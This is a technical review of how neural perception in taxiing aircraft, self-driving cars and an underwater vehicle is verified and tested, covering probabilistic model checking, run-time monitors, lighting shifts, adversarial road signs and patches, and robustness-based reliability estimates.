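Because the probabilities are estimates, Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the chance of failure. The tool could handle only four decisions within two hours, and only when they left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never classified a left heading as right, so the model gives this error zero probability. But with zero cases in 2,101 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Including the unseen errors in a smaller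 calculation hardly changed the intervals. This suggests that leaving them out matters little for a system that fails this often, but it would matter more for one that had to be safe over millions of decisions.

### A guard that rejects suspicious pictures

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, which checks each picture before the controller uses the network's estimate. To build it, they ran the network on 5,554 other pictures and recorded the values of the neurons in three of its last layers. A decision-tree algorithm then found rules, each describing a combination of values that occurred only when the estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule covered 755 pictures. If a new picture matches a rule, the guard rejects it and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

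Of the 11,108 pictures, 82.1% pass the guard. Heading accuracy rises from 70% on the full set to 76% on these pictures, and position accuracy rises from 62% to 66%. The effect of these modest gains grows over several decisions. With the guard, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three decisions falls from about 0.9% to 0.4%, again calculated from the published probabilities. Much of the improvement comes from pictures in which the aircraft points right, where accuracy rises from 52% to 63%.

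The model almost certainly underestimates how often the system would abort. It treats each picture as independent, so the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, a problem that spoils one picture, such as a low sun, will usually still be present when the camera takes the next.

The guard does not use local robustness, which Păsăreanu and colleagues mention only as another check that a guard could apply if the check is fast enough. They could not use ready-made checks for TaxiNet, partly because the network outputs numbers instead of classes and partly because they had no access to its training data. If a robustness check were the guard, its safety benefit would depend on how much more accurate the network is on the pictures that pass, which can be measured with a confusion matrix but not with a robustness proof.

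### Deriving what the network must guarantee

A failure probability measures how safe the system is with the current network, but doesn't specify what a better network would have to do. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive this requirement from the rest of the system. They analyse the controller and the aircraft without the network, and compute the weakest condition on the network's estimates that is enough to keep the modelled aircraft safe. It is the weakest such condition because any network that violates it can cause a failure.

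This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning. Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft, M₂ the camera and the network, P the safety property and A the condition on the estimates. The rule is:

- if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds,
- and M₂ satisfies A,
- then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

A model checker can prove the statement about M₁, which is a finite model of ordinary software and simple motion. Nobody can currently prove the statement about M₂, because that would require a mathematical description of every picture the camera might take. Tests and run-time monitors have to support that statement instead.

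Păsăreanu and colleagues first confirmed that the system never fails if every estimate is correct, which rules out faults in the controller. They then allowed the network to output any estimate at any time and worked backwards from the failures to find the estimates that the condition must exclude. Their smallest model has three position bands (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres from the centreline) and three headings, which gives nine possible estimates.

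One of the resulting specifications covers an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centreline and points more than about 12 degrees to the right. In words, the network must then report one of the following:

- right of centre, pointing right (which is correct);
- right of centre, pointing straight;
- near the centre, pointing right.

Two of these three estimates are wrong but harmless, because the controller responds to all three by turning left. The other six make it either continue straight, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway, or turn further right, which takes it past 35 degrees.

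In other positions, more of the estimates are acceptable. If the aircraft is right of centre but points straight, six of the nine are acceptable. One of them is "left of centre, pointing right", which is wrong about both position and heading but makes the controller continue straight. If the aircraft is near the centreline and points straight, all nine are acceptable, because no single command can cause a failure from there.

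Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for this specification. The paper lists the network's error rates for the three-band model. If errors in position and heading are independent, as the model assumes, the network gets the dangerous case above exactly right only 31% of the time but gives one of the three safe answers 74% of the time. Accuracy understates the network's safety in this case, although a 26% chance of immediate failure is still far too high. Overall accuracy can also overstate a network's safety. More than a third of Boeing's test pictures come from the central band of the five-band model, where the network estimates the position correctly 84% of the time and a mistake does the least immediate damage. In the outermost bands, it is correct only 25% of the time on the left and 36% on the right.

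The specification also differs from local robustness. If a slight change to a picture moves the estimate from "right of centre, pointing right" to "right of centre, pointing straight", the network fails a robustness test at that picture but still satisfies the specification. A network that reports "near the centre, pointing straight" for the same picture and every slightly altered copy is locally robust, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

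For testing, engineers need only pictures labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner already uses such specifications to help work out requirements for the network. In a safety case, the specifications would serve as the contract between the part of the argument that rests on proof and the part that rests on test results.

### A monitor that keeps the aircraft safe by stopping it

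The condition can also serve as a run-time monitor that aborts as soon as the network violates it. The aircraft does not know its true position during operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second, stricter condition that uses only the estimates. This condition has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 position bands instead of three, the condition has 301 states and the model 92,709, and the computation takes 82 seconds. Such a monitor is small enough to run on board. PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft with the monitor never violates either safety property.

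The published code shows how the monitor can guarantee safety without access to the true position. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor starts from a known position and updates its state with each command that the estimates trigger, so within the model its state always gives the aircraft's actual position. It aborts when the next command would be dangerous.

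The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's movement. A crosswind or uneven braking would make the aircraft's real position drift from the monitor's record, and the monitor cannot correct that record. A safety case would need either a side claim that the aircraft moves as the model predicts or a model that allows for drift.

The monitor also aborts often. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated how likely two networks of different accuracy were to violate the condition. For both, the probability approaches 1 as the number of decisions grows, although more slowly for the more accurate network. With a monitor, an aircraft using an inaccurate network can satisfy the two safety properties but may rarely finish its journey. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the aircraft stops and what is behind it, which the model does not cover.

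### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

These analyses simplify the aircraft's movement and summarise the pictures as probabilities. The VerifAI toolkit instead runs the whole system in a simulator and searches for conditions in which it violates a requirement. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues connected VerifAI to the flight simulator X-Plane and tested an early version of TaxiNet. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and direction. Boeing did not tell them which pictures it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

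The requirement was stricter than staying on the taxiway. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The failure rate is therefore about 45% if the specification is the centreline requirement, but about 9% if it is only to stay on the runway.

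VerifAI records the conditions of each run, which helps to explain the failures. TaxiNet performed poorly in dim early-morning light. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where a crossing runway interrupts the painted lines. On clear afternoons its performance varied erratically. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic behaviour disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true values in the failing runs, the system always met the requirement, so the network was responsible for all the failures. A proof that the network is robust to small pixel changes would not cover any of these conditions.

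Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on the same number of pictures, this time drawn from the full range of simulated conditions, and the share of successful runs rose to 82%. A version trained with extra pictures from the intersection and the start of the runway reached 86% and left the runway in only 0.5% of runs, but it performed worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. When they added intersection pictures to the training set of the 82% network and trained it further, success fell to 73%. Fixing one known failure can therefore introduce others, and any evidence in a safety case about the old network has to be collected again for the new one. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment.

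Random runs can miss rare failures, so Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) covered the starting states systematically in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They placed a grid of about a million points over the aircraft's position and heading on a stretch of runway, used X-Plane to render the camera image at each point, and recorded the steering command. They used these commands to compute approximately which starting states eventually lead off the runway, then repeated the calculation with perfect estimates.

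From some states near the edge, the aircraft will leave the runway even with perfect estimates, because it can't turn back in time. The network's errors make more states unsafe, mostly those where the aircraft is near the edge and points outwards. In these states, the camera image shows little of the runway and the network's errors are unusually large. The derived specification also allows the fewest mistakes there.

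### Representative data and changing light

The 2023 probabilistic analysis explicitly assumes that the test pictures are drawn independently from the distribution of what the camera will see in use, and that this distribution stays fixed over time. Păsăreanu and colleagues call relaxing these assumptions a challenging but important task.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's pictures into a bright and a dark set to test how much the assumption of fixed conditions matters. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright pictures and 53.87% on the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointed straight, the network classified 964 bright pictures correctly and misclassified 44 as on the centreline but pointing left. On the dark pictures, it made this mistake more often (621 pictures)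 than it gave the correct answer (499).

Watson and colleagues built a separate table of probabilities for each lighting condition and calculated the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within 40 decisions. They assumed at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts on the centreline and pointing along it, and that it otherwise starts in the worst possible state.

| First 20 decisions | Next 20 decisions | Chance of failure |
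|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | Pooled data | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is calculated as if the light could switch between bright and dark at random before every picture, which doesn't happen at any airport. The figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A regulator who saw only the pooled figure would reject a system that might be acceptable if its operational design domain were limited to daylight, and would not learn that darkness is the main problem.

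A confidence interval does not reveal this kind of error, because it accounts only for the uncertainty from a limited number of pictures and assumes that they come from the right distribution. With 11,108 pictures, the 95% interval around the pooled heading accuracy of 70% extends less than one percentage point either way, but the accuracy in the dark is 16 points lower.

Watson and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability of failure that holds even if nobody knows in advance how the light will change. Suppose that, from any permitted distribution of starting states, a block of 20 decisions fails with a probability of at most ε, and that the aircraft that have not failed are again in a permitted distribution. Then the probability of failure within k blocks is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Like the invariant in VerSAILLE, the permitted set lets one check cover a sequence of any length. For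 bright light they proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% after ten blocks. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε is 0.306, and the bound is 84% after five blocks. They warn that the absolute numbers come from a coarse model and should be treated with caution.

Even after the data are split by light, the pictures within each set are still related. The model draws each picture's error independently, but an intersection or a shadow causes many errors in a row. Fremont and colleagues saw the worst failures between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second takes 30 seconds to cross that stretch. To capture such runs of errors, the model would need states for the cause, such as "at an intersection", with separate error probabilities for each.

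As with the shuttle, the camera's pictures also depend on how the vehicle is steered. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute TaxiNet's better performance on the centreline to training runs in which the aircraft mostly stayed on that line. A poorly steered aircraft spends more time near the taxiway's edges and so has a different operational profile.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure whether a model still applies in a new environment. They replace each probability in the table with an interval, and the model checker uses the worst values within these intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. The result is a minimum probability of safety with a confidence level, for example "with 95%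 confidence, the system is safe in at least 99% of runs". So far they have tested the method on an artificial waypoint-following task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

Peper and colleagues recommend using the median confidence over all states as the overall confidence, because the minimum is too sensitive to states with little data. The median would be risky for TaxiNet. Its failures pass through a few states near the edge, where data are scarce (398 of Boeing's 11,108 pictures come from the far left), and the median could be high even if the model were wrong about all of these states.

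Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, include physical conditions such as lighting in the proof. They replace the camera with a small neural network that generates a picture from the vehicle's state and these conditions. A verifier can then cover every lighting value within a stated range, even if the light changes at every step. For taxiing, they measured only how closely the generated pictures match simulated ones, at 8 by 16 pixels. They ran the full verification on a car that must brake for an obstacle. Using colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, they divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, proved 4,677 safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved.

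These proofs apply to the generated pictures. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the real camera, so a safety case would need separate evidence that the generator reproduces every relevant feature of the scene. For instance, a generator trained on pictures without runway intersections would not produce the pictures on which TaxiNet failed.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) changes the system rather than the analysis. In a simulated version of the taxiing task, the perception network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate, and a shield restricts the controller's actions based on that set. The controller can then act cautiously when a picture is ambiguous. The sizes of the sets still depend on calibration data, which may not represent actual use.

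### Robustness proofs for a runway object classifier

Airbus has studied a different network for taxiing, which classifies objects on the ground as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing, and could help pilots notice threats. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines a prototype with about 8,000 ReLU units. Its inputs are 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, cropped around an object in videos from real flights. The prototype correctly classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%).

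Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, a neural network verifier, to test local robustness around the correctly classified pictures. They considered three kinds of change: noise, which can alter each pixel independently; brightness, which adds the same amount to every pixel; and contrast, which stretches or compresses the differences from an average grey. For noise and brightness, they report results for the 1,097 pictures whose analysis finished in time.

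| Change to the picture | Pictures proved robust |
|---|---|
| Noise up to 5% of the brightness range | 235 of 1,097 |
| Noise up to 10% | 14 of 1,097 |
| Brightness shift up to 10% | 1,073 of 1,097 |
| Brightness shift up to 50% | 958 of 1,097 |
| Contrast change up to 50% | 839 of 1,145 |

At 5% noise, the verifier found a change that altered the class in another 325 pictures and gave no result for the rest. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because brightness and contrast depend on weather and time of day, which nobody can control, while better cameras and filtering can reduce some of the noise.

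Part of the difference between noise and brightness follows from the definitions. Adding 5% to every pixel is one of the changes that 5% noise permits, so any picture that is robust to the noise is also robust to the brightness shift. At equal sizes, the results therefore could not have shown less robustness to brightness than to noise. The brightness result is still informative, and a uniform shift is closer to a real disturbance than independent changes to single pixels. But dusk on a real taxiway also brings long shadows, headlights and glare, which do not change every pixel by the same amount.

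The study does not establish that the aircraft will avoid hitting people and vehicles while taxiing, which is the system claim that would matter to an airport. The analysis excludes the 197 misclassified pictures, some of which may show people. Every picture is already centred on an object or on empty ground, so the study does not test whether the system would find the object in the full camera view. The analysis also leaves out the controller, pilot and braking distance, so it can't show whether missing a person in one picture leads to a collision or whether the next picture corrects the mistake in time.

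The work on TaxiNet suggests how to fill part of this gap. Engineers would first model what happens after each classification, such as a warning to the pilot or automatic braking, and work out which mistakes are dangerous and for how long. Confusing a vehicle with an aircraft might be harmless if the response to both is to stop, just as two wrong estimates are harmless when TaxiNet's controller turns left anyway, but classifying a person as empty ground would be dangerous. Engineers could then focus robustness proofs on changes that turn "person" into "nothing". This requirement is narrower than keeping all four classes fixed and more clearly connected to harm.

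## Adversarial objects tested on whole driving systems

An adversarial object is a physical object, such as a road sign with a printed sticker, altered so that a neural network misreads it. Researchers usually measure how often an attack succeeds at the component level, by counting the share of pictures in which a detector misses the object. An attack succeeds at the system level if the vehicle violates a requirement, for example by running a stop sign, leaving its lane or hitting someone. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on driving AI, found that only 25.4% of papers evaluated effects on the whole system. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%.

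As with the shuttle and the pedestrian, the effect on the vehicle depends on when the misses occur.

### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of a published attack and an object detector. The detectors were three versions of YOLO, a fast and widely used design, and Faster R-CNN, which is slower. The team printed full-size signs altered by the attacks, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance band.

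They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) in the SVL driving simulator. The car's software combined a standard object tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo (an industrial self-driving system) and conventional controllers for speed and steering. The simulation randomly deleted correct detections at the rates measured on the printed signs, instead of running the detectors.

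Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed the altered signs 5% to 71% of the time, depending on the combination. In ten trials at each speed, the car never ran a stop sign.

The figures for YOLO v5 help explain this. The last column is for a later attack that Wang and colleagues designed to take the vehicle into account.

| Distance to the sign | Missed, unaltered sign | Missed, published attack | Missed, vehicle-aware attack |
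|---|---|---|---|
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4–5 m | 0% | 8.8% | 16.5% |

At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to stop. The published attack works well at long range, but between 20 and 25 metres the detector detects the sign in 88% of images, leaving the car just enough distance to stop.

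The averages also overstate the stickers' effect. The published attack scores 41% because each distance band counts equally. By the same measure, YOLO v5 misses an unaltered sign 26% of the time because the sign is too far away. YOLO v2, the detector behind the 71% figure, misses the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the sticker added only about five percentage points.

### Tracking and braking margin

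A tracker links detections in successive pictures into one object with a position and a speed. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, explain how tracking protects against detection errors. The tracker starts a track once the detector has found an object in several pictures in a row, and deletes it only after a longer run of misses. They use settings from earlier work, which require 6 detections to start a track and 60 misses to delete it at 30 pictures per second.

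To erase a sign that the car has already found, an attacker must therefore cause 60 misses in a row. If each picture is independent, a detector that misses the sign 90% of the time has a 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, chance of missing it in all of 60 given pictures. Even at a miss rate of 98%, the chance is only about 30%.

The protection from tracking depends heavily on the settings. The Baidu Apollo settings that Wang and colleagues list delete a track after six misses. If the detector misses an object in 90% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of six misses in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Tracking does not help with an object that the detector has not yet found. It adds a delay, because the tracker waits for six detections, and a car at 35 mph travels about 3 metres in that time.

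Attacks can also target the tracker. Jia and colleagues found that if the detector reports an object slightly out of place, the tracker can misjudge the object's movement and lose track of it. On recorded driving videos, errors in two or three consecutive frames were usually enough to cause this. Tracking can fail without an attacker too, as it did before the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe.

The car's braking strength provides another safety margin. When Wang and colleagues reduced braking from 6 to 3.4 metres per second squared, the car drove past the stop sign in 20% to 50% of runs at 35 mph under the published attack on YOLO v5, depending on the tracker settings. With the weaker braking, the car needs about 36 metres to stop. At that distance the detector finds even an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of images, so the sticker may not have caused all of these violations.

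Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, and worked every time in the other two. These cars store a detected sign's type and position until they have passed it, however long that takes, which is one likely reason for the low success rate.

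An attack that hides a sign from such a car must succeed every time the car could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If there are ten independent opportunities and the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, hiding a sign works about 0.1% of the time and creating a false one works 99.9% of the time. A design that protects against missed signs can therefore make the car more vulnerable to false ones, which could cause sudden braking.

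### Attacks that take the vehicle into account

Wang, Luo and colleagues then modified the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and tracker. For YOLO v5, the average miss rate rose from 41% to 62%. The rate of stop-sign violations rose from zero to 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. Across all the combinations they tested, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. At 25 mph, the car needs only about 10 metres to stop. With YOLO v5, it ran the sign in 10% of runs at that speed, and only after they had improved the attack further.

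A moderate change in the component-level score thus accompanied a very large change in the vehicle's behaviour. The extra misses occurred 15 to 30 metres from the sign, where the car has to detect it to stop in time.

The paper concludes that none of the earlier attacks had any system-level effect, but in its further simulations, with a pedestrian in place of the stop sign, an unmodified published attack that uses a printed T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of runs. The vehicle-aware version raised this to 82%.

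The simulation may also have overestimated the car's performance because, like the TaxiNet model, it treats each picture's error as independent. Real misses tend to come in runs, and long runs make a tracker fail.

### Road patches and errors that add up

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied automated lane centering, which steers a car along the middle of its lane while a human driver supervises. An error in a single picture has little effect here too, because the software limits how fast the steering angle can change. At 45 mph, even a command to steer by 90 degrees moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next picture arrives.

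A printed patch on the road affects many consecutive camera frames, and the car drifts further off course with each one. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, such patches caused OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to steer the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of cases. The car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average, while a driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react.

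A few correct detections can be enough to make a car stop at a stop sign, because the tracker retains them. But in lane centering the errors accumulate, and on a local road the car leaves its lane after drifting less than 30 centimetres. Adversarial patches 12 metres long worked in 66% of scenarios when they were designed to account for the vehicle's motion, and in none when they were designed using only a single image.

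No single experiment covered the whole path from a printed patch to a collision. In a 1:12 scale model, a real camera filmed a printed patch, and the resulting steering command was within 5% of the intended angle. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. On a real Toyota Camry, the researchers fed the error directly into the software, with no patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes in all ten trials, even though its automatic emergency braking was switched on. An argument that combines these results needs a side claim that a full-size patch on a real road would cause the error injected in the Camry trials.

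### How an error travels from the model to the vehicle

In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) used 21 papers to trace how an altered object affects the whole vehicle. The object changes a model's input, the model makes an error, other components act on that error, and the vehicle's behaviour deviates from its requirements. Steering-angle errors usually take the vehicle off its path. Missed objects and false detections lead to collisions or sudden changes in speed, and misreading a traffic light can cause the car to ignore it.

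Researchers design some of the attacks to cause a particular model error because it will produce a specific failure. Other attacks cause arbitrary errors, and the researchers then observe what the vehicle does. The targeted approach is more effective but requires more knowledge of the system.

The taxonomy cannot show how often model errors affect the vehicle, because it excludes papers that reported no system-level failure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also found little research on why some errors have no effect.

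*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports tests in which researchers disturbed the data from a physical vehicle's camera and its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The vehicle still completed its route under several camera disturbances at their highest intensity, although these strongly degraded the model's output. One lidar disturbance had only a modest effect on the detector but ended the run after 10% of the route. Another caused a failure even though the detector's output was almost normal. A detector's error rate was therefore a poor guide to the vehicle's behaviour.

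An experiment can use physical hardware without testing system-level success. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) measured steering deviation in a small robot car that follows a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. On the robot's own steering scale, the average deviation was 0.018 in normal driving. It rose to 0.27 when they projected false lane lines onto the track, and to 0.27 or 0.42, depending on the method, when they altered the pixels in software.

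Nguyen and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by about 57 of the 255 brightness steps, far more than the 2 to 8 steps in the robustness proofs described earlier. The stronger pixel attack ran on the robot's own computer and cut its frame rate by more than two thirds. The lower frame rate may itself have disturbed the steering. The researchers acknowledge that steering deviation is only a proxy and that they did not measure lane departures or collisions.

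The choice of requirement also matters, because a test that counted only crashes would have missed the attack in *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Crash* attacked two driving models with images on a screen carried by a vehicle ahead. In simulation, each model followed that vehicle to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. In the runs checked for traffic violations, the car ran no red lights, though it failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. It also braked hard less than half as often as in normal driving.

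Component-level scores can also mislead developers about defences. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on two learned planners retrained on dangerous scenes. One set of scenes gave one planner, DiffusionDrive, the lowest collision rate in replayed recordings, where its decisions don't change what happens next. In closed-loop tests, where they do, retraining on that set raised its collision rate slightly, from 37.5% to 38.8%. Retraining on scenes tailored to the planner instead reduced the rate to 19.2%.

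### What a safety case can claim from these tests

A vehicle may still be safe if its detector fails a robustness test, because the errors may occur too far away to matter or be too brief for the tracker to drop the object. The failure is a reason to test the whole vehicle. A vehicle that passes has withstood the attacks in that test but may still be vulnerable to others. The simulated car, for example, obeyed every stop sign until the attacks were designed to account for its braking and tracking.

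A closed-loop test can support a claim such as "at up to 35 mph, with these tracker settings and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops at signs altered by these five attacks". The claim should state these conditions because gentler braking alone changed the result. Supporting the claim also requires more runs, because with no violations in ten runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a violation.

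In Assurance 2.0 terms, each known attack is a possible defeater of the claim that the car obeys stop signs. A closed-loop test can confirm or refute that defeater for one version of the vehicle, but it cannot refute the broader defeater that some other altered object would work. For natural variation, such as differences in pedestrians' appearance, engineers can at least state a range in the requirements, as the developers of the braking system SMIRK did. But attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so no operational profile gives the probability of each attack.

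A robustness proof could help here because it covers every alteration of a given kind, including ones nobody has tried. The closed-loop results indicate that such a proof would be most useful if it showed that, with any sticker up to a stated size, the detector still finds the sign often enough to start a track before the car has to brake, and to keep that track. For a car at 35 mph that needs 20 metres to stop, the track would have to start before the car is within 20 metres of the sign.

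## An underwater vehicle whose safety claim is built from robustness measurements

Unlike deliberate attacks, ordinary disturbances such as camera noise or cloudy water have probabilities that engineers can try to estimate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) turns measurements of local robustness into a failure probability for a learned component, then uses that probability in the safety case of an underwater inspection vehicle. The method includes a technique for each of the four steps in arguing from the network's robustness to the vehicle's safety.

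Dong and colleagues measure astuteness, which is robustness with the added requirement that the label be correct. They add this requirement because a robust classifier can be unreliable. For example, a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust, since no change to the picture can alter its answer. The term comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which calls a classifier astute at a picture if it gives the correct label to every input within a small distance of that picture. Dong and colleagues use a graded version, the share of inputs in a small region that the network labels correctly. The share it labels incorrectly is the region's error rate.

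### Adding up the cells

The method estimates the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), which is the chance that the network mislabels the next input it receives in use. The pmi depends on the operational profile, or how often each input occurs in use, because an error on a common input raises the pmi more than an error on a rare one. Testers often ignore this profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers can then spend their budget finding errors that would hardly ever occur in use.

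The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input met in use falls into cell i.
3. Estimate the error rate λᵢ in that cell by running the network on random inputs from it.
4. Add up the products: λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an underwater camera looks for pipes and that its pictures fall into only three cells.

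| Cell | Probability in use | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe in clear water | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Pipe in silty water | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Pipe half buried in sand | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0077 |

The network mislabels 0.77% of the pictures, and about two thirds of these errors come from the rarest cell. If half-buried pipes made up 10% of the pictures at another site and pipes in clear water made up 81%, the same network would have a pmi of 5.3%.

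Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a unit square into two classes. They estimated from the labelled points that the classes are 0.004013 apart, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 by 250, or 62,500, cells. They estimated the operational profile with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hill over every recorded point and adds up the hills.

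The estimated pmi is 0.004891, or about 0.49%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. An unweighted average over all cells gives 0.30%. The weighted estimate is higher because the network makes most of its errors near the border between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

### Why the bound is so narrow

The upper bound is only 0.000008 above the estimate, apparently in part because of an arithmetic slip. The paper's formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. With the printed variance of 0.000004, the bound would be about 0.0088. The printed bound fits only if the calculation left out the square root or the variance column contains standard deviations.

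The bound also depends on the estimates for all cells being independent, so that their errors mostly cancel out. If 62,500 equally important cells all erred in the same direction, the standard deviation would be √62,500 = 250 times as large, and the bound calculated from the printed figures would rise to about 0.0069. The correct bound is probably between the printed value and this one, because neighbouring cells share the same evidence. The smoothing width in the density estimate is 0.2, or 50 cells, so one unusual cluster of recorded points shifts the estimates for thousands of cells together. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice and say they assume it largely to keep the mathematics tractable. They suggest that Bayesian estimators could relax the assumption.

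A more serious warning is the network's error on separate test points, which is 0.0180, almost four times the upper bound. If the test points come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, this error is also an estimate of the pmi, and it doesn't require cells. If the true pmi were 0.49%, a test set of 1,000 points would produce 18 or more errors less than once in 100,000 tries. The low pmi estimate and the test error therefore can't both be right unless the test set is very small or unrepresentative, yet Dong and colleagues take the low estimate as a sign that the network is robust.

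A likely cause is how the method treats empty cells, which contain no recorded point and so have no known label. The method samples inputs from such a cell, runs the network on them and takes the most common answer as the correct label. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell therefore scores an error rate of zero there, which is the problem with the "dog" classifier on a smaller scale. In the invented example, suppose that the network calls every half-buried pipe a gas tank and that nobody has labelled such a picture. The true pmi is then 1.27%, but the method reports 0.27%.

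The method rules this out by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if there are regions where the network performs very badly, and say that such regions would need a new detection mechanism or more human labelling. Anyone building a safety case has to look for exactly these regions, such as the one containing wheelchair users in the shuttle example.

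### From points to pictures

The space of pictures is too large to divide into cells. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and dividing the range of each into only five parts gives 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, cells. Dong and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and reconstructs an approximate picture from them. They use 8 numbers for MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR-10. They estimate the operational profile in this compressed space, reconstruct pictures from it, and measure the error rate in a small region of pixel space around each reconstruction. They can test only a sample of regions, so they report a weighted average of the error rates in that sample.

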